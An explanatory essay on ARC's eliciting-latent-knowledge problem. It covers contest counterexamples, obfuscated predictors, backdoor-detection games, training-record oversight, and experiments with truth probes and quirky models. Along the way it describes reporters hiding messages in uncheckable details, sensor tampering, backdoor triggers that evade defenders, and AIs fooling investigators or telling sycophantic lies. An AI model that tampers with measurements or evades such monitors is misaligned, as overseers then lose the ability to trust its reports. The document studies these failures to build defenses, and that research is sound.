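A reporter only has to pass on what the predictor represents, so a predictor that forecasts footage without representing the diamond at all isn't a counterexample.

A convincing counterexample should have a feature that tracks the fact in question and improves the forecasts. The question should also be about something definite in the world, with visible effects that people roughly understand. The predictor should be able to predict how people talk about that thing, even in hypothetical cases. It should also forecast better in the scene at issue than it would if the reporter's false answer were true. Christiano and colleagues leave the final decision to human judgment, which has been enough so far because the failures have been obvious.

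One can object that the condition already assumes some of what the method is trying to find. If a feature of the predictor tracks the diamond and improves its forecasts, then the diamond plays a role in the predictor's model as well as in ours. The class therefore tests a method only where the predictor's ontology overlaps with the human one, even though it seemed to allow any ontology. Without overlap, nothing in the predictor would make the direct translator a more natural choice than the human simulator. Developers could then define the translator only if they already understood everything the predictor represents.

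The overlap can also differ in kind. One predictor might track the diamond's position and rely on stones staying where people leave them. Another might follow the messages of guards, thieves and dealers, and infer where the diamond will turn up. Both track the diamond, but only the first uses anything like the ordinary idea of an object. The penalty on late variables assumes a further similarity, that the predictor works through events in roughly the order they happen.

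ARC's examples suggest a weaker requirement than a shared concept. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that describes the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks it whether a chair is the same one they sat on a minute ago. The predictor may not represent chairs as objects, but something in its model must account for why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. If nobody touched the chair, "yes" is a good answer. If somebody replaced it with a carefully chosen copy, the resemblance has a different cause, and it is clearly wrong to say that the chair has been there all along.

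A commenter on the announcement of ARC's report makes a similar argument about the diamond. A translation may lose much of what the predictor represents, but it can still be unambiguous whether what people call "the diamond is sitting there" happened.

The predictor and the human must therefore share a cause that plays the same part in explaining what both of them observe. This is enough to determine which answer is honest, but not to show a method where to look. M₃ meets ARC's conditions, since its forecasts depend on the diamond and its coefficients determine where the diamond is, but method A still found the pixels first. The objection is right that the problem would be hopeless without some overlap, but the overlap may be too complicated to help much in practice.

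### The 2022 prizes

A proposal could win a prize in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) contest without solving the problem, but it had to survive every known counterexample, so that the breaker needed to add something new to the test case. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported 30 proposals from 25 people, and ARC awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end, there were 197 proposals, according to *ELK prize results*. ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. It had offered up to $50,000 for an especially promising new idea.

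ARC found a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals:

| Proposal | What defeats it | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The simulator uses that state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the footage | Honorable mention |
| Penalize reporters that help another AI predict people | A scrambled simulator gives the same answers but is useless for other tasks | Honorable mention |
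| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | The reporter hides messages in details nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon | Prize |
| Require similar internal states to produce similar answers | The predictor stores sentences, and adding "not" is a small change with a large effect | Prize |
| Limit how many of the predictor's variables the reporter reads | Fewer variables may reveal what people will believe than what is true | Prize |
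| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The compressor simulates a person and keeps only what that person would believe | Prize |
| Change an answer, alter the predictor to match, and check the consequences | The reporter treats a small alteration as a coded instruction and invents suitable consequences | Prize |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | The predictor adds a new way of forecasting, for which a simulator is simpler than a translator | Prize |

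In the example given for the proposal about similar states, a robber repeatedly puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera. The first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. The tenth takes about two thousandths of a second and falls between two frames, so no viewer can see it. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Penalizing sudden changes would catch the human simulator if similar events always had similar representations, but in a predictor that stores sentences, they don't.

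Some counterexamples are less secure than others. A human simulator might have to list every possible world to compress the predictor's state in the ideal way, and ARC wasn't sure that any feasible computation could come close. ARC treated the possibility of a shortcut as a further pessimistic assumption, which is why the proposal earned a prize.

In a worst-case analysis, the breaker can keep adding assumptions to a counterexample as long as nobody finds a contradiction. On average, though, each added assumption may make the counterexample much less likely to match a trained predictor. If a counterexample needs five features, and each occurs independently in a quarter of trained predictors, all five occur together in about one in a thousand. But the features may not be independent, since very large predictors could easily have several of them at once, and nobody has measured how common any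 of them are.

The contest produced many new moves for the builder, but no method that withstood every attack and no argument that such a method is impossible. Most proposals explored ideas that ARC had already considered, and ARC was surprised by how much they converged. ARC has since changed direction. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes the change and says that the original problem made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out a plan to record structure as it forms during training, because reading the finished weights alone might be hopeless in the worst case.

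## Predictors that no efficient method can read

Limiting the size of predictors may not make the problem manageable, even though most of the predictors that defeated ARC's penalties were enormous. Cryptography gives reason to think that some small, fast predictors may store what they represent in a form that no efficient method can recover from the weights.

### Obfuscated programs

The formulas (x + y)² and x² + 2xy + y² always give the same answer but involve different steps. Someone could completely hide which formula a program uses by sharing a table of its answers instead of the program, because both formulas produce the same table. But a program with 300 bits of input needs a table of 2³⁰⁰ rows, far too many to store.

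An indistinguishability obfuscator hides the choice without the huge table. It is an efficient, randomized procedure that turns a program C into another program O(C) and meets two conditions:

- O(C) gives the same output as C for every input.
- If C₀ and C₁ have the same length and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell O(C₀) from O(C₁) noticeably more often than by guessing.

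An algorithm is "efficient" if its running time grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The obfuscator is efficient, so O(C) is at most polynomially larger than C.

Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard, but it is far too slow to use. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) says the mainstream designs would run for longer than the lifetime of the universe. It describes a newer design that is much faster but still infeasible and relies on less tested assumptions. Nobody knows whether an obfuscator can withstand quantum computers. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) notes that the current lattice-based candidates all rest on new assumptions, many of them already broken.

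A worst-case guarantee has to cover obfuscated predictors even if nobody ever makes one. For example, two SmartVault predictors could forecast the same footage for every plan but differ in what they represent as happening under plan 17. In one, the diamond is still on its pedestal, and in the other, a thief has swapped it for a perfect copy. Someone could then pad both predictors to the same length and obfuscate them.

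Suppose an efficient method A, given only the weights, usually produced a reporter that answered "safe" about plan 17 for the first predictor and "stolen" for the second. Running A and asking the reporter about plan 17 would then distinguish the two obfuscated programs, which the second condition rules out. The reporter must therefore answer "safe" about equally often for both predictors. Unless it usually declines to answer, it will often give a false answer about at least one of them.

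Yet each obfuscated predictor has a good reporter that is small and fast, which is the original predictor with its direct translator attached. For this class, the weak claim that every model has a translator is true, but the strong claim that one efficient method finds them all is false. A method with unlimited time could find them by trying every original program and every random choice the obfuscator might have made.

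Whether the second predictor still represents the theft after obfuscation depends on an exact definition of "represents", which ARC doesn't have. One could argue that it no longer does, but typical obfuscation methods still carry out the original computation in encrypted form.

### A test for primes that some composites pass

Ordinary training doesn't include an obfuscator. In Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), Christiano looked for a similar difficulty in a case where nobody is hiding anything. His best example is the Fermat test for whether a number n is prime:

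1. Pick a random number a smaller than n.
2. Divide aⁿ by n and keep the remainder.
3. If the remainder is a, the number passes.

Every prime passes, and nearly every number that passes is prime. But 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 also passes for every choice of a. If a prime p doesn't divide a, a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. For the three prime factors of 561, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So when a is not divisible by one of these factors, dividing a⁵⁶⁰ by that factor leaves remainder 1, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. When a is divisible by the factor, a⁵⁶¹ and a both leave remainder 0. Composite numbers that pass for every a are called Carmichael numbers.

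The Miller-Rabin test exposes 561 by also looking at smaller powers. Since 560 = 16 × 35, it starts with 2³⁵ and squares repeatedly:

| Power of 2 | Remainder after dividing by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2³⁵ | 263 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 166 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |

The square of 67 is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 divides 67² − 1 = (67 − 1)(67 + 1) = 66 × 68. A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. But 561 divides neither 66 nor 68, so it is composite. For any odd composite number, at least three quarters of the possible starting numbers show this, so the chance that twenty random tries all fail is less than one in a trillion.

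Suppose people know only the Fermat test and use it to search for a prime with some further property. Below a million there are 78,498 primes and 43 Carmichael numbers, so a number that passes is almost certainly prime. But if half the Carmichael numbers have the property and only one prime in 10,000 does, they will find about 21 Carmichael numbers and 8 primes.

In Christiano's analogy, a number that passes the test corresponds to a plan whose predicted footage looks good. Primes correspond to plans that really go well, and Carmichael numbers to plans that tamper with the sensors. If tampering is easier than doing the job, a search for plans with good-looking footage will mostly find ones that tamper, even if tampering is rare among ordinary plans.

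The Fermat test doesn't distinguish 561 from a prime. A predictor like this wouldn't "know" whether the diamond was there and couldn't answer honestly even if somebody trained it to. Under the definition in ARC's 2021 report, a reporter fails only if the model knew better, so this predictor's reporter wouldn't fail, and the guarantee could hold even if the vault was empty. Christiano is reluctant to use a word as vague as "knowledge" to exclude such cases, since an AI could do harm without knowing it.

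The analogy doesn't show that such predictors exist, because there are good tests for primes. Besides Miller-Rabin, there is a randomized test based on the fact that, for a prime n, the polynomials (a + X)ⁿ and a + Xⁿ have the same coefficients modulo n. Christiano had no example of a function that can give the same output by two clearly different mechanisms that nobody knows how to tell apart efficiently.

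But knowing the Fermat test isn't enough to find a better one. People used it for centuries before they found tests without such exceptions in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to convert it into one automatically. Likewise, a network might learn the Fermat test easily, while Miller-Rabin, which is somewhat more complicated, might be much harder to learn. Here too, the weak claim is true but the strong one is in doubt. Christiano hoped to specify the better test by marking a few parts of the Fermat test to randomize. If the marks needed fewer parameters than the test itself, finding them might be no harder than learning the test was.

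In 2022, he gave a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. If the claim is false, the penalties in ARC's 2021 report can't help, because no loss function, even with perfect labels, can teach a reporter to make a distinction that no efficient reporter can make. *Imitative generalization*, the search for the best change to people's own world model, would also have difficulty, because the best hypotheses would be opaque predictors too. But that might only make the system uncompetitive, not lead it to tamper.

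Some ways around this rely on further facts about tampering. Developers could make sensors so robust that tampering is harder than protecting the diamond, although Christiano finds it frightening to depend on the defenders staying stronger. Or they could make the sensors robust enough that tampering never happens by accident, and then look for signs that whatever proposes the plans is trying to tamper. But that component may be no better than the predictor at telling tampering from real success.

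### Which classes permit detection

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask a more exact question. A backdoor is a change that makes a function behave differently on a particular input, the trigger, and almost the same everywhere else. For which classes of functions can a defender recognize the trigger when it arrives? They define success by a game over a class F of functions that take n bits and answer 0 or 1:

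1. An attacker who knows the defender's strategy picks a distribution over inputs and a function f in F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function f* in F that differs from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a new random input or f* with x*. The defender also gets the function's full description and as many random examples as it has time for, and must say which pair it has.

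F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The trigger must be random because, if the attacker could choose it, f and f* could swap roles, and in general no defender could do better than guessing.

For a defender with unlimited time, the best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. For rules of the form "answer 1 if the reading is above t", d is 1, because no such rule answers 1 for the lower of two readings and 0 for the higher. For a neural network, d is roughly the number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center's summary of the paper.

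The defender estimates what a more typical function would output on the given input. It labels a batch of random inputs using the function it received, predicts the output on the given input from that batch alone, and repeats this with new batches. If most of the predictions differ from the function's actual output, it reports a trigger. This works because each batch is small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ.

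If d is a million and ε is one in a billion, a batch of 200 million inputs has at least an 80% chance of missing all the differences. With enough batches, the proof bounds the defender's chance of error at about 15dε, or 1.5%. ARC argues that a deceptive model would have to satisfy a similar condition on ε, because ordinary training would correct a model that differed from a cooperative one more often.

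But predicting from the batches in this way takes exponential time. What a polynomial-time defender can do depends much more on the class.

**Learnable classes.** A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples of any function in the class to produce, with high probability, a rule that is nearly always right. The defender can use this algorithm to predict, so every such class is efficiently defendable, provided ε is below some polynomial bound. The definition requires only that some efficient algorithm can learn the class, not that gradient descent can.

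The reverse isn't true. Christiano and colleagues consider a class of 2ⁿ random functions, any two of which almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no f* close enough to f to use, yet no efficient algorithm can learn the class. Their proof assumes that every program has access to a shared source of random answers, but they conjecture that a similar class exists without one.

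**Decision trees.** A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to see how many bits the tree checked.

Suppose x* reaches a leaf at depth k in f and at depth k* in f*. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, and such inputs make up at least 2^−(k + k*) of all inputs. If ε is 2⁻⁶⁰, then k + k* must be at least 60, so at least one of the leaves is at depth 30 or more. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one in a million random inputs get that deep. A defender that reports a trigger whenever the depth is 30 or more will therefore almost never be wrong.

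This takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defense "mechanistic" because it uses how the function reached its answer. This result is the closest to what a reporter needs, but it is hard to extend even to Boolean formulas, which combine bits with AND, OR and NOT. In an example by Thomas Read, no step in the formula looks unusual on the trigger, although an equivalent formula would show immediately that something rare had happened.

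**Polynomial-size circuits.** A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, and circuits of polynomial size can express essentially anything a neural network can. If indistinguishability obfuscators exist, along with functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, this class is not efficiently defendable. Even when f and f* differ on a single input, no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than a coin toss. The circuit still contains the information needed to tell them apart, and a defender with unlimited time can extract it. With 300-bit inputs and a VC dimension of a billion, the proof bounds that defender's chance of error below 10⁻⁸⁰.

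Polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically fall between these cases. They aren't efficiently learnable if a certain problem in number theory is hard, and it is an open question whether they are efficiently defendable.

A method would win this game if it could determine, for any network and any plan, whether the network treats that plan as an exception. Under the same assumptions, no efficient method can do this from the finished weights for every network of polynomial size. So limiting the class to small networks isn't enough. The class must also exclude obfuscated networks, or the method must have access to more than the finished weights.

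The positive results are less useful for alignment than they look. A deceptive model chooses when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, so the trigger isn't random. A defender that trains new models may also reproduce the problem, because a similar learning process produced the deceptive model. The tree defense avoids this second weakness, but few other defenses do.

The paper's appendix also considers an average case, in which f comes from a fixed distribution and the attacker chooses only f*. The defender draws a random function close to the one it received and checks whether the two functions agree on the given input. This defense only has to work well for typical f, so it can give a better guarantee when the hard functions are rare.

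### Letting the method watch training

The attacker's secret key would reveal the trigger, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a variant of the game in which the defender gets a record of all the attacker's computations. ARC's 2026 plan applies the same idea to ordinary training. Under the plan, an overseer would monitor training and note each new piece of structure as it enters the weights. The notes would serve as advice for an estimator, a program that calculates, without relying on samples of the model's behavior, how often the model will do something. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimated chance of catastrophe. The discussion of priors covers how well such estimators do on random networks, before there is any structure to note.

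The estimator is meant to reflect everything the model has learned. Suppose the model learns that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, and no person knows this. If the overseer recorded that fact when the model learned it, the estimator can take it into account when the model recommends the chemical. ARC has said it is "very loosely correct" to describe this as training a second model that is honest by design.

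AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, shows why a record of training can be so informative. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so a short program describes the network completely. But that program is very slow. ARC suggests the advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last.

In the schema, the method becomes A(M, T), where T is the record of how training produced M. The class then consists of pairs (M, T), so it leaves out any network whose training record is missing. Someone who downloads another developer's finished weights can't use the method unless the record or the advice comes with the weights.

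A method with access to the training record still needs a restricted class of predictors. A training program could be obfuscated too, and then a record of its steps might reveal no more than the final weights do. The plan therefore relies on ordinary training being more transparent, perhaps because gradient descent changes the weights in small steps. The primality example is a harder problem, since a complete record of a network learning the Fermat test might contain nothing that helps to recognize 561. ARC admits that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and turning it into advice.

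### Christiano's bet on the cost of explaining

Watching training is competitive only if finding the structure takes little compute compared with training. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) gives an early argument that it might. If an explanation has no more parameters than the model, a random search for the explanation should take no longer than a random search for the model. For the same to hold when a search improves the model in small steps, each update to the explanation would have to be no larger than the matching update to the model.

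Explanations can be larger than models, however. The rules of the Game of Life fit in perhaps 200 bits, but explaining some pattern in the observations could require describing an object made of 250 cells. ARC responds that such an object matters only if it appears fairly often when the model runs. A search using about as much computation as the model should then also find it.

Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, says in *Returning to ARC* that its plan depends mainly on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it, which he considers much riskier and gives a "less than 50-50" chance. Mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of surprising patterns by hand. He hopes that if gradient descent can find far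 more complicated behaviors, it can also find their explanations, once researchers know how to set up the search.

He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

A method would stop being competitive if the compute needed to explain a model grew even slightly faster than the compute needed to train it. Suppose that training takes 10²⁶ operations. If explaining the model always takes twice as many operations as training, the total is three times that of training alone, which is already a lot for a method that should be competitive. If the number of operations for explaining grows as the 1.1th power of the number for training, explaining takes about 400 times as many operations as training. ARC says it is prepared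 to give up on any method that scales worse than training does.

The history of the Fermat test is some evidence against the bet, because people found the test centuries before they could reliably tell primes from the composites that pass it. This evidence isn't decisive, since the delay doesn't measure how much work the better tests needed. There is still little evidence from neural networks. Christiano says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the models in AlgZoo, a set of small trained networks, would be a huge milestone.

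People couldn't read an explanation of this kind. For a chess program, it would let developers calculate the chance of winning from a given position with less computation than playing many games. It wouldn't include a statement that the program wasn't trying, but the calculated chance of winning would fall in games where it wasn't. One commenter objected that even a complete explanation doesn't determine which differences inside a model matter to people. For a takeover, Christiano's example is to ask how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong. He concedes that this fails if the AI could also fool the investigators, and that ARC still has to work out how to refer to the causes of what people observe instead of the observations.

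## Models trained by gradient descent on human data

People only obfuscate predictors deliberately. Developers train predictors with gradient descent, and the most capable ones largely on text that people wrote. Either fact might exclude unreadable predictors from the class of models that an ontology identification method must handle. The two facts need separate arguments because developers also use gradient descent on data that people didn't write, such as camera footage and protein structures.

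### What gradient descent can produce

Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that changing weights in small steps, as gradient descent does, does little by itself to limit which predictors a network can learn. If some algorithm learns a task in polynomial time from a polynomial number of examples, then stochastic gradient descent can reach nearly the same accuracy on a network of polynomial size, with starting weights computable in polynomial time. The difference in accuracy shrinks to zero as the inputs get longer.

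The proof constructs a network that imitates the algorithm. Some of the weights serve as the algorithm's memory, and each training example changes them as the algorithm would. The starting weights don't depend on the function to be learned, and a single starting network can work for every task that is learnable within a fixed polynomial limit on examples and time. The result still holds when the gradients contain small errors.

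A learner could work out how the SmartVault behaves, store the room as waves like M₃, and then obfuscate the result. If efficient obfuscators exist, every step is efficient, so some specially built network would carry out the whole procedure under gradient descent. The theorem guarantees only accurate answers, but in its proof the network imitates the learner, so the trained network would also hold whatever the learner keeps in memory. A builder in ARC's game therefore can't rule out a predictor just by requiring that gradient descent find it. The builder must also fix the architecture and the starting weights.

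The theorem assumes that the network learns from one example at a time. If each step instead uses the average gradient over all possible examples, plus a little noise, the network can't learn some easy tasks in a practical number of steps. Suppose there are n switches, and a lamp lights whenever an odd number of the switches in some hidden set are on. The task is to predict whether the lamp is lit. Simple algebra is enough to find the hidden set from little more than n examples. But any two different sets give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs, so averaging removes nearly all the evidence about which set is right. Abbe and Sandon show that, for large n, this kind of gradient descent fails if it takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps.

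Real training uses batches of examples, which fall between these extremes. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, found that what gradient descent can learn depends on the batch size b and on ρ, the size of the rounding steps in the gradient. If bρ is below 1/8, gradient descent can still imitate any learner. Meeting this condition with a batch of 1,000 examples takes about 13 bits of precision. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², gradient descent can do no more than a learner that receives only approximate averages over the data.

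Abbe and colleagues note that deep networks often train at low precision, so this limit may apply to some real training runs. But it restricts which tasks a network can learn, not how it stores what it has learned. A learner that receives only averages can still store its results as waves.

### What ordinary networks tend to learn

Developers normally start training from random weights instead of specially built ones. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) examined which functions such weights produce. Its test network takes seven yes-or-no inputs, has two hidden layers of 40 units each, and gives one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible settings, so each function can be written as a string of 128 answers. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them.

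Every function that random weights produced frequently was simple, meaning that its string of answers compresses well. If the weights had produced all possible functions equally often, nearly every string would have looked like a series of coin tosses. This bias toward simple functions also affects training, since trained networks made more errors on new inputs when the function they had to learn was more complex.

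*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that this bias holds approximately for a wide range of random starting weights. It disappears when the weights are initialized in what the paper calls the fully chaotic limit, where all functions become equally likely.

This is of limited help in ontology identification because the bias is toward simple *functions*. M₁, M₂ and M₃ all compute the same function, so they are equally simple by this measure, even though method A can read only two of them. A bias toward readable formats would have to be shown separately, and experiments with seven inputs can't show it because networks that small have no world model to read.

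Separately trained networks may have something in common internally. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model described the internal states of larger Llama and Mistral models better than explainers matched to those models did.

### The argument from human text

Training on human data may lead a network to represent the same things people do, even though gradient descent itself doesn't favor them. Suppose a network has to predict the next word of a detective story. In chapter two a thief replaces a diamond with glass, and in chapter nine a jeweler examines the stone and gives a one-word verdict. The writer chose that word by keeping track of the diamond, the thief and the fake, so a network that also tracks them will predict it better than one that doesn't.

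The same concepts also help a model predict police reports, insurance claims and newspaper articles, so it is efficient to represent "diamond" once and reuse it. Human concepts are among the causes of human text, so a good model of the text should include them. A model trained on footage is under less pressure to learn them, because a diamond affects the pixels but the *concept* of a diamond plays no part in producing them.

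If this is right, a predictor trained on text already contains the variables that a reporter needs. Christiano and colleagues had a similar hope for predictors in general. They found it plausible at first sight that a predictor must build an understanding of the situation, and that the most natural way to answer questions is to translate this understanding into words.

The argument covers only concepts that help predict what people write. A developer might train a network first on text and then on vault footage. The network could then represent a theft in a story with the human concept and a theft in the vault with some other quantity that predicts pixels more efficiently. Finding "diamond" in the part that handles stories wouldn't help the vault's owner.

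### The same data make the human simulator cheap

A more serious difficulty is that text records what its author believed. If the jeweler mistakes the glass for a diamond, the next word is "flawless", and a network that predicts "fake" has a higher loss. EleutherAI's project page on eliciting latent knowledge makes the general point that human writing contains many falsehoods, so a model that predicts the likeliest next words will sometimes produce a false statement. To predict text well, a network must represent people's beliefs, including false ones.

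That can change which of the two reporters ARC's complexity penalty favors. In the illustration with 1,000 cells per object, the simulator was longer than the translator (about 13,000 bits to 5,000) because it contained the whole human world model. But if the predictor already computes what a human witness would conclude, the simulator needs only an instruction for finding that result. If the instruction takes 500 bits, the penalty favors the simulator by about 4,500 bits.

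Human data may shorten the translator too, perhaps also to about 500 bits, if the predictor has a variable for the diamond itself. The two reporters are then nearly the same length, and at 20 bits per labeling mistake, as in the earlier illustration, a single wrong label is enough to favor the simulator. So human data make a short translator more likely to exist, but also make it easier for training to find the simulator instead.

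Some evidence suggests that language models represent both what is true and what people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used linear probes, which multiply each number in a network's internal state (its activations) by a fixed weight and add up the results, so that a probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. One probe separated true statements from false ones. Another separated falsehoods that people of some past era believed from falsehoods they didn't. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, which suggests that the models represent truth and past belief separately. The paper cautions that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

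### Experiments with planted errors

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the first experiments on this question in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" did. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Training eight language models on each of twelve tasks gave 96 quirky models.

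They then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A probe that followed Bob's errors scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on the right answers scored 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of that gap, for a score of about 0.79. It recovered 89% when the test questions weren't harder than the training ones. A method that used no labels and learned from all the examples recovered only 15%.

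*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. Each program has a list containing a diamond object. A protector and a robber each run some code, and three measurements then check the vault's hardness, shine and printed description. In one program, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector's code makes the other two checks pass.

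The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 others. In 10% of the others, all three measurements passed although the diamond was gone, but the detection methods had no labels identifying these programs. The best methods beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets, though they fell short of the maximum. The diamond task was easy for a model trained on the true answers, so the difficulty was in extracting the answer without those labels.

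Mallen and colleagues also fitted a detector to Alice's easy questions and used it to flag unusual activations, with an AUROC of 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such detectors were partly relying on the name. They replaced Alice and Bob with sixteen names each and tested detectors on names absent from the detectors' training data. This made detection harder on most tasks, and no detector worked for every model and task. The best detector averaged 0.94 on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, but 0.79 on a Llama model with 8 billion. On tasks other than arithmetic, every detector averaged below 0.8 on the Llama model, and many were close to chance.

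A method that looks for "anything unusual" can therefore succeed by finding something unusual but unrelated to honesty. For the vault, this might be a new guard's name or different lighting.

### When human labels mislead

In the quirky experiments, the probes learned from correct labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) studies gender prediction, a task at which pretrained models are far better than people. The human labels were 60% accurate on the test set and 54% accurate on the training set. Models prompted with these labels didn't show their full ability, and neither did commercial chat models. The paper's method did better without any human labels. It searches for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another.

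A method without labels can find only concepts that already stand out in the model. To show this, the researchers invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun. The model could not have learned this preference, and the method did no better than guessing. An owner whose idea of a "safe" diamond is slightly unusual would have the same problem, which is one reason the full claim needs A(M, H).

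Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested unsupervised elicitation when another feature stands out more than truth. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model pairs of solutions to math problems, one right and one wrong, and changed one of the two at random. When the change was a mention in the prompt that a character agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2.

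The result about agreement matters most for the vault, because a human simulator also substitutes somebody's beliefs for the truth. Similarly, when the researchers asked for the factual correctness of political statements, nearly every method returned labels that fit the speakers' political leaning better than the facts.

Another test used computer commands, some of them malicious. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as they might be in ordinary use, most methods scored below 0.75. The exception was a probe trained on a simple labeled task, comparing the sizes of numbers. It scored 0.87 on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on the one with 8 billion.

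The methods were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no right answer, as on math. ARC asks only about clear cases, but a reporter that can't tell clear cases from unclear ones may answer both confidently. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people want these methods for questions where they have no correct answers to compare with.

### Truth probes in new domains

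If a model represented truth in one place for every subject, a probe trained on simple facts would also work on vaults. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this, mainly on a Llama chat model with 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics) worked well on the other four.

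Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, little better than guessing. To produce these lies, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again after adding that the user had, say, a PhD in mathematics and believed a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer. Sycophantic lies are the case that matters most for a reporter, because they are very close to the answers a human simulator gives.

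A single probe trained on all the domains at once, including the lies, worked well in every domain. So a direction that covers all of them exists, but the researchers found it only because they had labeled examples of the lies. This is another example of the gap between the weak and strong claims, since this model has a translator for these questions but a method trained only on the easy ones doesn't find it.

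Ordinary post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, widened the gap. Probes trained on four of the five kinds scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original text predictor and 0.62 in the chat version. Reinforcement learning is another reason for doubt, because rewards can favor representations that aren't needed to predict human text.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. Pushing the activations along subject-specific directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers, but pushing them along the general direction slightly lowered it. So the general direction tracks the truth but may not improve the model's predictions. ARC's signs of knowledge include both tracking the truth and improving predictions.

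Other studies disagree about how far probes transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes generally fail on new tasks, although they transfer between several sets of factual questions. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, probes trained on simple facts did better on a broad exam than probes trained on the exam itself, for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The choice of layer may explain some of the disagreement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes from layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on simple statements but misclassified nearly every negated statement, so they would have classified "the diamond is not in the vault" as false when it was true. Probes from middle layers didn't have this problem.

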